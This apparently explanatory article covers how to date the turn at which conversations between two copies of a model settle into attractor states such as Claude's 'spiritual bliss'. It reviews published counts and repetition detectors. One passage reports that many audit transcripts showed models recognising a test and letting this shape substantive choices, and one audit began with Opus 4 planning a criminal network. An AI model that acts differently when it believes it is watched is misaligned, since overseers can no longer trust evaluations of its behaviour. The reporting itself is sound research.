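# How to decide when a conversation between two copies of a model has reached an attractor state

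## Two copies talking, and what it means for them to settle

A large language model is a program that continues a given text. Developers train chat models such as Claude, GPT and Grok to continue a conversation with a human user, but an experimenter can put a second copy of the same model in the user's place. In the resulting conversation, called a self-dialogue, each copy receives the other's output as its input.

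Many conversations between two copies of a model drift into a recurring pattern and stay close to it when no task is set. Researchers call such a pattern an attractor state if conversations from different starts move towards it and then tend to stay in it. Anthropic (2025) described the best-known example in *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*, where conversations moved towards profuse gratitude, spiritual language, emoji and near-silence, a pattern it named "spiritual bliss". In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan (2026) found that two instances of GPT-5.2 tend to turn to engineering and the design of systems instead. The arrival turn is the turn at which a conversation has reached the attractor state, by some stated criterion.

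People want to know the arrival turn mainly so they can compare models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of such experiments, lists seven Claude models that went through the same set-up, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The arrival turn can also be used to compare stages of a single model's training. When aryaj and colleagues tested saved intermediate versions (checkpoints) of the openly released model OLMo, every conversation at one checkpoint locked into word-for-word alternation, while a later stage of training produced far more varied text. An arrival turn would quantify that difference. Experimenters who know when conversations usually settle can also save compute by stopping them soon afterwards.

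### The loop

In *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, Henry Zhang published the core of a roughly 300-line program that connects two instances of Claude.

1. The experimenter gives both instances the same system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. Zhang used "You are a helpful assistant".
2. The program sends an opening message, "Hello there", to instance A as though a user had typed it.
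3. A produces a reply. The program stores it in A's history as A's own words and in B's history as a message from the user.
4. B produces a reply, which the program stores in the same way and passes back to A as the next user message.
5. The program repeats the last two steps until something stops it.

Each instance receives its whole history on every turn. The two histories contain the same words with the roles swapped, except that in Zhang's program B's history lacks the opening greeting, since B's first input is A's reply to it. The loop has no natural end because a chat model has to produce some output for every input, so a farewell from A reaches B as a new user message and prompts another farewell. Zhang watched this continue for dozens of exchanges. One Claude model eventually produced the text "[No response]", which the program delivered like any other message.

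The experimenter therefore has to end the conversation. Zhang stopped his program by hand, but most studies stop every run (one complete self-dialogue) after a number of turns set in advance, called the horizon. In some runs, Anthropic also let the instances end the conversation themselves, and they did so early.

Studies differ in what the instances are told at the start. Anthropic used short invitations such as "You have complete freedom". Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, told each instance that it was an AI agent in dialogue with another AI agent, free to explore any topic, and opened with "Hello!". Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, constrained the conversation much more. They placed the instances in an imagined online forum, assigned them opposite sides of a controversial topic and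 opened with a neutral statement about it. In a control condition, both instances were plain discussants. These differences affect any count of turns. Zhang's instances had no information about their partner, and his runs began with a dispute over which of the two was the real Claude. If the prompt resolves that question beforehand, the count no longer includes those turns.

### Thirty turns or sixty messages

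In this literature, "turn" can mean one message by one speaker or one message from each. Lopez-Sola and colleagues make their usage clear by describing each dialogue as "a 60-message conversation, with 30 turns per speaker". Anthropic reported "30-turn" interactions without defining the word, so a reader cannot tell from that figure alone whether a run held 30 messages or 60.

If a pattern begins at the twentieth message, its arrival turn is 20 when each message counts as a turn, but 10 when a turn is one message from each speaker. A reader who compares the two numbers will wrongly conclude that one model settles twice as fast as the other. In the examples below, a turn is one message from each speaker, but counts from published studies keep their original units.

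Turns also vary in length. Lopez-Sola and colleagues limited messages to 400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) when they reached Claude through Anthropic's own interface, and set no limit for the other models. Late in a run, a message may shrink to an emoji or an invisible character. Two runs can therefore have the same arrival turn even if one produced many times more text than the other before it.

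### Fixed points, cycles and other borrowed terms

The term "attractor" comes from the theory of dynamical systems. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a dynamical system as a set of states and a rule, applied repeatedly, for how the states change. For example, when someone keeps pressing the same key on a pocket calculator, the state is the number on the display and the rule is the operation the key performs.

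A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. Under the square-root key, 1 is a fixed point because the square root of 1 is 1. A basin is the set of starting points that lead to the same end. Every positive number is in the basin of 1, since taking square roots repeatedly leads toward 1. Zero is also a fixed point, but no other number leads to it. A state can therefore be fixed without attracting others, so a single looping conversation is weak evidence of an attractor state. Stronger evidence requires several runs that start differently and end alike.

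In a cycle, the same states recur in the same order, as when repeatedly pressing the plus/minus key turns 5 into −5 and back. Wang and colleagues found something close to this when they had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. In their example, GPT-4o-mini paraphrases a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate. The filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8, and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9. The round 9 sentence is the same as the round 7 sentence except for one added word.

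An absorbing state is one that the system never leaves. A gambler who has lost all his money and can borrow none is in an absorbing state because he cannot place the bet that would change it. A metastable state is one that the system leaves only rarely, and over a short period it can look exactly like an absorbing one. Suppose that a conversation has a 1% chance of leaving a pattern at each turn, and that it enters the pattern at turn 10 of a 30-turn run. The probability that it stays for the remaining 20 turns is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 0.82, so the experimenter would see no exit in roughly four out of five such runs.

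Real transcripts contain all of these shapes, at least on the surface. Two instances of GPT-5.2 that aryaj and colleagues had started on the topic of rock climbing ended by repeating the same line about gym grades to each other, word for word, which looks like a fixed point. In a run with an OLMo checkpoint, one instance kept disclaiming personal desires and the other kept thanking it for its understanding, a cycle of two. In the metastable case, a run with Claude Opus 4.5, the instances said goodbye and exchanged four empty messages, and then one of them remarked that trading silence was itself a loop. If the run had stopped just before that remark, a reader would have taken the silence for the end state.

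The 30-turn limit has caused a dispute of this kind. In another Opus 4.5 run from the same collection, one instance claimed to have been a human facilitator all along. A commenter on the post argued that this was a temporary slip, because the other instance had replied with a question and the conversation would have continued if not for the limit.

### Why a conversation has no exact resting place

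None of these terms transfers to a self-dialogue without adjustment. In the paraphrasing experiment each step depends on the latest text alone, so that

$$T_{n+1} = P(T_n),$$

where $T_n$ is the text after round $n$ and $P$ is the model's act of paraphrasing. If the same text comes up twice, the model faces exactly the same input twice. In a self-dialogue the input is the whole transcript. Write $h_t$ for the transcript after $t$ messages and $m_{t+1}$ for the next message. Then

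$$m_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t + m_{t+1}.$$

In the first expression, the model draws the next message at random, with probabilities that depend on the whole transcript so far, arranged from the point of view of the copy about to reply. In the second, the program adds that message to the transcript.

A self-dialogue has no fixed points or cycles in the strict sense, because the transcript grows with every message and so never repeats. Two identical goodbyes are different states, because the later one has more goodbyes before it. This difference can affect what the model says next. In the Opus 4.5 run, an empty message got an empty reply three times, but the fourth empty message got a comment on the silence.

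Random sampling adds a second difficulty, because the same transcript can lead to different continuations, so even a very strong pattern may break. But patterns can survive randomness. Wang and colleagues still found their two-step cycle when they raised the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, although the paraphrases differed more from one another. The recurrence is then only approximate, and whoever is testing for an attractor has to decide how close a repeat must be to count.

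Researchers who write about attractors in conversation usually acknowledge that they use the term loosely. Ko and Geiping call the regions where their conversations end "attractor-like basins", by analogy, and find that these regions are broad and contain a good deal of variation. (They use "basin" for the end region itself, whereas in mathematics it means the starting points that lead there.) Bricknell (2026), in *Mapping LLM attractor states*, compares attractors to gravity wells and describes them as patterns that "resist perturbation up to a point", but warns that the analogy is limited.

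A practical solution is to test whether some property of the latest messages has settled, rather than the conversation as a whole. The property might be their exact wording, their theme, or their position in an embedding, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Such a property can recur even though the transcript cannot, but its current value does not determine what comes next. One property of a conversation can also settle while another keeps changing. For example, some of the OLMo runs ended in farewells about harbours, tides and guiding stars, with the same structure and sentiment each time but in new words. A test for repeated wording would detect no settling in these runs, while a test for theme would detect it quickly.

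### Four choices behind every arrival turn

An invented run of 30 turns shows what a researcher has to decide. In turns 1 to 6, two instances trade facts about animals. They thank each other in turns 7 and 8, both say goodbye in turn 9, and go back to discussing the octopus in turn 10. From turn 11 to the end they only say goodbye, and from turn 18 onwards each instance repeats its previous message word for word. If the first criterion is that the theme must be farewell for three turns in a row, and the researcher records the first of the three, the arrival turn is 11. Each of the following choices can change it.

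1. **What to observe.** With repeated wording in place of theme, the arrival turn becomes 18. The observation also has to follow the conversation turn by turn. Kyle Fish of Anthropic, interviewed in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, describes sorting finished conversations by topic and mood, which can show where they went but cannot date the arrival. Lopez-Sola and colleagues followed two properties along each run, the position of every message in an embedding and a phase label from a judge (a language model that labels text).

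2. **Which values count as the attractor.** If thanks count as well as farewells, turns 7, 8 and 9 already satisfy the criterion and the arrival turn is 7. Lopez-Sola and colleagues faced this choice with a scale of six ordered phases, and they took the last two together as spiritual bliss. Had they accepted only the sixth, no run could have arrived earlier, and some might have arrived later or never.

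3. **How long the values must last.** This is the persistence rule. If a single turn is enough, the brief goodbye in turn 9 counts as arrival, although the conversation left the theme again at once. A longer requirement screens out such visits, at the price of missing a pattern that begins just before the horizon.

4. **Which turn to record.** A researcher who reads the finished transcript can record turn 11, where the lasting stretch begins. A program that watches the run as it happens cannot know until turn 13 that the stretch has lasted three turns, and someone who wants to know when to stop will record 13.

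The same conversation now has arrival turns of 7, 9, 11, 13 and 18, and none of them is an error. A run that has not met the criterion by the horizon has no arrival turn and is called censored. If the horizon was 30 turns, the researcher knows only that the run will arrive after turn 30, if it arrives at all.

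## What has been reported for Claude, and what those counts measure

The best-known figures on Claude's self-dialogues come from section 5.5 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). They are shares of conversations, a time at which some conversations ended, and counts of words and emoji. None of them gives the turn at which a conversation reached an attractor state, and only some help narrow down when Claude reaches spiritual bliss.

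Anthropic ran the self-dialogues as part of a welfare assessment of Opus 4, which looked for signs that the model might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. It wanted to observe behaviour that might exist independently of human users, and apparently did not set out to measure timing. The system card labels its excerpts with phrases such as "early interaction" and "late interaction" and does not give turn numbers.

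### Four figures for Claude Opus 4

The highest figure, 90–100%, is the share of conversations in which the two instances "quickly dove into philosophical explorations of consciousness", self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. Anthropic does not define "quickly" or explain why the figure is a range. If a researcher counted this kind of philosophical talk as the attractor state, a conversation could reach it as early as turn 1, because the first message in one excerpt already asks what it is like to be an AI. The figure shows that nearly all conversations had the same early topic, but not how many went on to reach spiritual bliss.

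The closest thing to an arrival turn is a statement about how far conversations had got by the end of the experiment. By 30 turns, most of them had turned to "themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness", and they commonly included Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Let $T$ be the arrival turn of a randomly chosen run, and let

$$F(t) = P(T \le t)$$

be the share of runs that have arrived by turn $t$. "Most" means that $F(30)$ is greater than one half, so the median arrival turn is 30 or earlier. How much earlier is unknown. Suppose that 60% of the runs reached these themes. All of them might have done so at turn 10, or all at turn 29, and Anthropic's statement would be equally true. The number 30 is simply the horizon that Anthropic chose. A reader who takes it for the time that Claude needs has mistaken the length of the experiment for its result.

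Only one of the figures is a time, the roughly seven turns after which instances ended the conversation when they had that option. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but they typically stopped without any spiritual exploration, emoji exchanges or silence. Most of these runs therefore cannot be counted as arrivals at turn 7, and runs that end early need separate statistical treatment. They do suggest that profuse gratitude can appear within about seven turns and that bliss usually takes longer. Even this is uncertain, because being able to leave may make instances wrap up sooner. Anthropic also does not specify whether seven is a mean or a median, or whether it stands for seven messages or fourteen.

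The remaining figure comes from Anthropic's automated audits rather than from self-dialogue. In these audits, Opus 4 had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and an auditor tested how it behaved. The model entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of these interactions. In one of them, it began by planning a criminal network with anonymous nodes and hidden payments, and finished with lines such as "The gateless gate stands open." For the audits, $F(50)$ is therefore about 0.13, and the median arrival turn, if there is one, is later than turn 50.

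The audits differ from the self-dialogues in partner, task and length, so the 13% does not mean that the same process was running more slowly. But it is better evidence of an attractor than the self-dialogues are, because the audits began with many different tasks and some still ended in the same state, while the self-dialogues all began with much the same kind of invitation.

### What the word and emoji tables count

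Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 self-dialogues of 30 turns each. These are some of the rows:

| Word or emoji | Share of transcripts that contain it | Average uses per transcript | Most uses in one transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| consciousness | 100% | 95.7 | 553 |
| eternal | 99.5% | 53.8 | 342 |
| dance | 99% | 60.0 | 531 |
| love | 95% | 52.8 | 411 |
| 💫 (dizzy star) | 65.5% | 29.5 | 511 |
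| 🙏 (folded hands) | 42.5% | 13.1 | 136 |
| 🕉 (om) | 32% | 10.6 | 180 |
| 🌀 (spiral) | 16.5% | 15.0 | 2,725 |

The counts cover whole transcripts. A transcript counts the same whether a word appears once, in the last message, or throughout the conversation, so the table can't show when a conversation reached an attractor state. For example, the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes the opening message of an Opus 4 self-dialogue, which starts with a glowing star emoji and asks what kind of consciousness the other model has. That first message already contains the word "consciousness", which appears in 100% of the 2025 transcripts, and an emoji that appears in 57% of them.

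We also can't tell from the table how many runs reached bliss. "Eternal" appears in 199 of the 200 transcripts, the folded hands emoji in 85 and the om symbol in 64. The estimate therefore ranges from about a third of runs, if the om symbol is required, to practically all of them, if "eternal" is enough.

A single transcript can also dominate the averages. An average of 15.0 spirals over 200 transcripts makes about 3,000 in total, and one transcript contains 2,725 of them (Anthropic notes that this is "not a typo"). The other 32 transcripts with a spiral contain about 275 in total, or fewer than nine each on average.

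The same counts would be far more informative if they were reported for each message. A researcher could then plot the rate of a word such as "eternal" and look for the turn at which it stops rising, although the rate would fall again once the messages were reduced to an emoji or left empty.

### How the 90–100% became a figure for bliss

In the card, Anthropic gives the 90–100% range for early talk about consciousness and uses "most" for the cosmic themes that come later. Some later accounts apply the range to spiritual bliss instead. The forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* opens with the claim that "~100% of open-ended interactions" between two copies of Claude 4 progress into spiritual bliss, and cites section 5.5 for it. Ko and Geiping also attach the 90–100% to bliss in their summary of Anthropic's finding.

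The mistake is understandable, because Anthropic also writes that conversations "consistently transitioned" from philosophy to gratitude and to spiritual or poetic content, which sounds stronger than "most". Kyle Fish, who set up the experiments, went further in the Asterisk interview he and his colleague Sam Bowman gave, recalling that "basically all of those conversations" went from consciousness to gratitude and then to something like bliss. He was milder in an interview with Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he said the models "pretty consistently seemed to land" there. Fish may well be right that nearly every run reached bliss, if bliss is defined generously. But he was recalling a night spent reading transcripts, and he gave no count or criterion.

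The difference affects how to interpret an average arrival time. If all 200 runs reach bliss within 30 turns, a researcher can average the turn at which each run arrived. If 60% do, 80 runs have no arrival turn, and the average describes only the 120 runs that reached bliss within 30 turns.

### The order of the phases

Bowman and Fish give better information about the order of events than about their frequency. Fish told Asterisk that conversations move from normal, coherent discussion of consciousness to increasingly speculative discussion, then to a "manic bliss state", and finally to a calm near-silence. Elsewhere in the interview he places spirals of gratitude between the philosophy and the bliss. According to Bowman, the original subject hardly matters. The instances discuss it until they reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the conversation, and then move on to bliss.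 If the conversation continues long enough, it calms down, and there may be many empty turns followed by a single candle emoji.

It is unclear which of these phases is the attractor state. Suppose that in one run profuse gratitude begins at turn 8, ecstatic spiritual language at turn 14 and silence at turn 24. Anthropic's 2025 description covers all three, so a researcher who accepts any of its elements will record turn 8. A researcher who requires ecstatic language will record turn 14, and must then explain why the conversation left the state ten turns later. A researcher who thinks the conversation settles only when it falls silent will record turn 24, and may record nothing in many 30-turn runs.

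Bowman accepted the writer Scott Alexander's explanation that models lean slightly in some direction, such as warmth, and that two copies amplify this by reflecting it back at each other. After 50 rounds of this, Bowman said, "you get mantras and spiral emojis". Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, objected that a process that feeds on itself should become more and more manic, yet these conversations wind down. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation fails, because by the same logic the early talk about consciousness should only have become deeper. He did not explain why the phases change.

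One proposal in *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* might meet Collier's objection. It suggests that every turn of a conversation raises some property of the text until that property reaches its maximum, and it lists simplicity, self-reference, confidence and resistance to contradiction as candidates. Simplicity would fit a conversation that winds down, because a blank message is simpler than a mantra, so simplicity could keep rising while the mania fades. Confidence fits less well, because a blank message expresses none. The post contains no measurements, but researchers could test the idea by scoring the property at every turn and checking whether it climbs steadily or jumps when one phase gives way to the next.

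Bowman's experience with prompts is further evidence that the pattern is an attractor. He seeded many conversations with instructions meant to produce the style of the "infinite backrooms", online transcripts of Claude instances talking to each other, often written as apocalyptic prophecy and formatted like a computer terminal. He got almost none of that style, and the conversations kept turning to bliss instead. Fish had expected that reaching the state would take a good deal of steering, and was surprised to find it in experiments he had designed to avoid leading the models. However, Bowman also said that a prompt that steers towards something else will prevent the bliss.

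### The 2026 tests, from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to a limited set of partners. For that card, Anthropic ran the series already mentioned, with 200 runs of 30 turns per model. It opened the runs with different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". It then analysed the topics, how the conversations ended, and "how long substantive engagement lasted before degrading into repetition or noise".

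That last measurement is very close to an arrival turn, with repetition or noise as the state reached. Anthropic gives no number for it in the section. The only remark about timing is that when the models invent a small task to pursue together, the structure "fades within a few turns".

The table below lists the other results. Values marked "about" are approximate figures from *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, which gives them alongside descriptions of the card's bar charts. The other values come from Anthropic's own text, and a dash means that text gives no figure.

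| Model | Most common main topic | End state reported | Average emoji per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | consciousness, 72% | – | – |
| Opus 4 | consciousness, about 35% | – | – |
| Opus 4.1 | consciousness | spiritual bliss, 32% | 1,306 |
| Haiku 4.5 | the conversation itself, 50% | single emoji, about 65% | – |
| Opus 4.5 | – | no spiritual bliss | 0.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | single emoji, 66% | – |
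| Opus 4.6 | performative side of the exchange, 46% | single emoji, 57% | – |
| Mythos Preview | uncertainty, 50% | circular talk about being unable to finish, 55% | 37 |

The 35% for Opus 4 is compatible with the higher figures from 2025 because the two tests measured different things. In 2025, a conversation counted if consciousness came up as a subject. That happened in 90–100% of conversations, and the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript. In 2026, a conversation counted only if the subject dominated, so a run could mention consciousness dozens of times and still fall under another heading. The 35% is also only approximate, because Anthropic confirms in its text that consciousness was the most common topic for Opus 4 but gives no percentage.

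The topics also overlap. The 2026 analysis counts consciousness, uncertainty, introspection and performance separately, but a conversation in which two models wonder whether their feelings are real could go under any of them. For Mythos Preview, consciousness is the main topic in fewer than 5% of conversations and uncertainty is the main topic in half. In the opening message that Anthropic prints as an example of uncertainty, one instance asks the other, "What's your experience like right now?" That conversation would very probably have belonged to the 2025 category, which included the nature of the models' own existence and experience. The fall from 90–100% for Opus 4 to under 5% for Mythos Preview therefore doesn't measure how far Claude has lost interest in the subject.

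Anthropic found the bliss pattern in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. The average number of emoji, which does not depend on how anyone labels a conversation, also fell from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5. This makes the change in how conversations end harder to dismiss as a product of labeling.

But the definition of bliss had also become narrower. In 2025 it included emoji exchanges and silence. For the 2026 analysis, Anthropic described it as long sequences of all-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, and put exchanges of single emoji and of blank messages in separate categories. The change matters a good deal if conversations pass through mania on the way to silence, as Bowman and Fish describe. A run that became ecstatic at turn 15 and fell silent at turn 25 fits the 2025 description of bliss, but in 2026 Anthropic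 would probably have counted it as an exchange of blank messages.

An end state also answers a different question from an arrival turn. Write $X_{30}$ for the state of a run at its last turn. A run cannot be in a state that it never entered, so under a single definition of bliss

$$P(X_{30} = \text{bliss}) \le F(30).$$

The share of runs that end in bliss equals the share that ever reached it only if every run that enters bliss is still there at the end. For Opus 4.1, 32% is therefore a minimum for the share of runs that had reached bliss by turn 30. The true share could be well above one half, which would put the median arrival turn within the experiment, or it could be exactly 32%, which would put the median after the experiment's end. For the same reason, some conversations between later models may have passed through bliss even though none ended there.

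Mythos Preview's most common ending is partly a result of the set-up, which gave the instances no way to end the conversation. In one excerpt, two instances write a sonnet together and then try to say goodbye. One promises not to answer if another symbol comes, but when one does and the program asks for a reply, that instance sends a turtle emoji. When Opus 4 could end the conversation, it tended to do so after about seven turns, and with the same option these Mythos conversations might have stopped at the first goodbye. The turn at which a conversation reaches this end state would largely measure how soon the models run out of things to say.

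Comparisons across the whole Claude series call for caution. Bowman told Asterisk that successive models differ in their training data, their fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour) and the weight given to each part of the fine-tuning. He said they are "so far from being controlled experiments" that the differences reveal little about where the behaviour comes from.

Korpman (2026) states in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* that Anthropic kept repeating the test up to Claude Fable 5.1. A newer card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, was out by 12 November 2026, when cheema (2026) criticised the card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* for leaving unclear how models behave when they recognise a test.

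That problem affects any attempt to repeat the 13% count from the audits. According to Anthropic's figures, as relayed by cheema, 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those for Opus 5 contained internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this shape a substantive choice. If a newer model drifted into bliss less often during audits, its awareness of the test might explain part of the difference.

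### One instance instead of two

Korpman's own experiments give reason to doubt that self-dialogue measures how spiritual a model is. He scored both self-dialogues and monologues, in which a single instance writes with no partner, for spiritual behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5% in self-dialogue and 98% in monologue. He found a similar increase for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, and to some degree for Opus 4.7, and reports similar results for models from other companies.

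When Claude lost the behaviour therefore depends on the test. In Anthropic's self-dialogues, bliss was a common ending for Opus 4.1 and had disappeared by the 4.5 generation. In Korpman's monologues, it was still almost universal for Opus 4.5 and became uncommon only with Opus 4.7 (12.5%) and Opus 4.8 (3.5%). Even then, an escalating series of other monologue set-ups, including one that offered the model a menu of topics, could bring it back.

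These results count against the explanation that Bowman favoured, in which two copies amplify each other's warmth. If bliss required this, an instance on its own should reach it less often, but Opus 4.5 reached it far more often alone. A weaker version of the explanation is still possible, because a model that writes a long monologue also receives its own earlier text as input and can build on it. A partner may even make bliss less likely, since two instances can thank each other and start exchanging farewells before either becomes ecstatic. Korpman's percentages are consistent with this possibility but do not test it.

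The 98% is of limited use for timing self-dialogues because, like Anthropic's figures, it is a share and doesn't show when the behaviour began. Monologues also have no turns, so to compare their timing with that of conversations, a researcher would have to measure both in a common unit, such as the number of words before the first spiritual passage. If the menu of topics included a spiritual one, the experimenter had already introduced the theme, and a high score would reflect the model's choice from a list more than any drift.

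The 5% is interesting in its own right, because Anthropic reported that bliss had disappeared entirely from self-dialogues by the 4.5 generation. Suppose that Anthropic and Korpman had counted the same thing under the same conditions, and that the true rate for Opus 4.5 was 5%. The probability that none of Anthropic's 200 runs would show it is then

$$0.95^{200} \approx 0.000035,$$

or about 1 in 30,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and the two counts very probably differ in their set-up or in what they accept as spiritual. The second possibility is easy to believe, since a conversation can be spiritual without all-caps affirmations and infinity symbols, and can stop being spiritual before it ends.

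Korpman's criticism applies more to the conclusions people have drawn from the self-dialogues than to the results themselves. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic claimed only that conversations between two instances no longer ended in bliss, and it had already noted in 2025 that the state also occurred outside such conversations.

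## Repetition and similarity thresholds

To find when a conversation reached an attractor state, a researcher needs a measure that can be recalculated after every message. The easiest to calculate is repetition, or how much of the latest message has appeared before, because a program can measure it without labelling any themes. Researchers have built several detectors that use repetition, mostly to catch models that get stuck while working on a task.

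### Five measures and a pair of messages

Take two neighbouring messages from the end of an imagined run:

- A: "Thank you for this lovely talk."
- B: "Thank you for this wonderful talk."

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* neighbouring words. Message B contains four 3-grams, and two of them ("for this wonderful" and "this wonderful talk") do not occur in A. The share of new 3-grams is therefore 2/4, or 0.5. For message $m_t$ in a longer conversation,

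$$\text{novelty}_t = \frac{\text{number of n-grams in } m_t \text{ that occur in no earlier message}}{\text{number of n-grams in } m_t}.$$

The Jaccard distance compares the sets of words in two messages and ignores their order:

$$d_J(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The two messages contain seven distinct words in total and share five of them, so their distance is 1 − 5/7, or about 0.29. Identical messages have a distance of 0, and messages with no words in common have a distance of 1.

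The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Together, A and B have 7 different words out of 12, a ratio of 0.58. B alone has a ratio of 1 because no word in it repeats, so detecting repetition between messages requires calculating the ratio over several of them together. The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, even in ordinary prose, because common words recur, so ratios are comparable only for texts of about the same length.

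The compression ratio is the size of a text after lossless compression divided by its original size. A compressor saves space by replacing a repeated passage with a pointer to its first occurrence. If it reduces messages A and B from 66 characters to 53, the ratio is about 0.80. If the pair recurred a hundred times, the original would grow a hundredfold but the compressed version would hardly grow, so the ratio would approach zero.

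Cosine distance compares the embeddings $u$ and $v$ of two messages by the angle between them:

$$d_{\cos}(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If A lies at (3, 4) and B at (4, 3), the numerator is 24 and the denominator is 5 × 5, so the cosine distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Of the five measures, only cosine distance can detect shared meaning expressed in different words. "I really enjoyed our conversation" has no words in common with A, so its Jaccard distance from A is 1, but a good embedding model should place the two close together.

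### From a distance to a turn

Let $d_t$ be the distance between message $t$ and the message before it, $\theta$ a cut-off, and $k$ the number of low values in a row that the persistence rule requires. The message at which the run arrives is then

$$T = \min\{\,t : d_t < \theta,\ d_{t+1} < \theta,\ \dots,\ d_{t+k-1} < \theta\,\}.$$

Here are invented distances for a run of ten messages:

| Message | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
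|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the previous message | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

With a cut-off of 0.10 and three low values in a row, the run arrives at message 7, which opens turn 4. If one low value is enough, it arrives at message 4, in turn 2, although message 5 is quite different again. With a cut-off of 0.05 and three low values in a row, the run is censored. The low value at message 7 means that it resembles message 6, where the repeated text first appeared, so the arrival could also be dated to message 6, in turn 3.

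In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested a persistence rule on models that reason at length before they answer, using an alarm based on the models' internal activity. When they required the alarm to last for several sentences instead of one, the false alarm rate on normal outputs from Phi-4-reasoning fell from 62% to 28%, but the share of loops they caught in advance also fell, from 84% to 74%.

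### Two base models in conversation

Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, applied a rule of this kind to exchanges between Mistral Nemo Base 2407 and Llama 2 13B. Both are base models, trained to continue text but not to act as chat assistants. The team ran 50 exchanges of 25 turns, each from a different seed sentence, with one output from each model per turn. One exchange started with a remark about train stations at night, moved on to a survey of coffee shops and ended in lines such as "I like to go to the local pharmacy."

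They read the transcripts and found that 35 of the 50 exchanges had fallen into repetition. The other 15 reached turn 25 without doing so. They then plotted four distances between successive outputs, starting with the cosine and Jaccard distances. The third used BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts shared phrases of several lengths. (With phrases of up to four words, A and B have a BLEU score of about 0.54 and so a distance of 0.46.) The fourth measured changes in coherence, an estimate of how well each output fits its input, based on which words tend to occur together.

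Cosine distance gave the clearest signal, dropping sharply and staying low in most of the exchanges that collapsed. The Jaccard and BLEU distances followed similar trends, but the coherence measure sometimes fluctuated until shortly before the collapse. Coherence can also, in principle, fail to distinguish a loop from a lively conversation, because the change in coherence is close to zero whenever every output fits its input equally well.

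For automatic detection, Maiti and colleagues declared convergence when a distance stayed below a fixed cut-off for three outputs in a row. They chose the cut-off for each measure by comparison with runs they had labelled by hand, but they do not report the cut-offs or how often the rule agreed with the labels. Anyone reusing the rule therefore has to find the cut-offs again. The paper says that repetition began anywhere from early in the exchange to the last few turns, but gives no average or distribution.

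These exchanges probably favoured repetition more than self-dialogues do. Each model received only the other's latest output, of at most 50 tokens, so a repeated output gave the next model the same input as before. In a self-dialogue, the copies also receive everything that preceded the repeat, and their chat training may have given them other ways to respond to repetition.

### The Mirror Loop detector

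DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, proposed numerical cut-offs for detecting loops when a model repeatedly revises its own answer. The model counts as looping when the cosine distance between successive versions averages less than about 0.05 over three iterations and fewer than about 5% of the n-grams are new. Both conditions must hold, so a model that keeps rewording the same answer does not count as looping.

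DeVilling planned to test the detector on 50 hand-labelled sequences, half of them loops, and expected more than 85% of its alarms to be correct and more than 80% of loops to trigger one. The October 2025 version of the paper includes this plan but no results. It also describes the thresholds as still to be calibrated, so 0.05 is only a reasonable starting guess.

The paper's main experiment, which used a simpler rule, gives some idea of how much such a guess matters. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash revised their answers ten times in each sequence, and half of the sequences had no outside check. DeVilling measured the normalized edit distance between successive versions, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled by length. A sequence reached a plateau when this distance averaged less than 0.05 over three iterations. Of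 the 24 unchecked GPT-4o-mini sequences, 9 reached a plateau, at a median of iteration 5. With a cut-off of 0.02, only 4 did, at a median of iteration 8. Both medians exclude the sequences that never reached a plateau, which were the majority at each cut-off, so neither is the typical arrival time for all 24.

A single cut-off is also harder for some of the three models to reach than for others. By iterations 6 and 7, the average edit distance in the unchecked sequences had fallen to 0.023 for Claude 3 Haiku but only to 0.167 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini's average had dropped by more than a third but was still far above 0.05. Differences in arrival turns would therefore partly reflect how much each model rewrites in general, as well as how fast it settles.

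### Detectors for loops inside one output

A repetition threshold can be set relative to a baseline. *EMO* (Xia, Tang and Deng, 2026) uses this kind of threshold because some Llama models occasionally filled an entire answer with a short cycle of text. Once an answer exceeds 4,000 tokens, the program compares the rate of new tokens in each of the last three 200-token windows with the rate in a 400-token baseline window. It stops the answer if all three rates are below a tenth of the baseline rate. For example, if 60% of the baseline tokens were new, it would stop the answer when each of the three windows had fewer than 12 new tokens.

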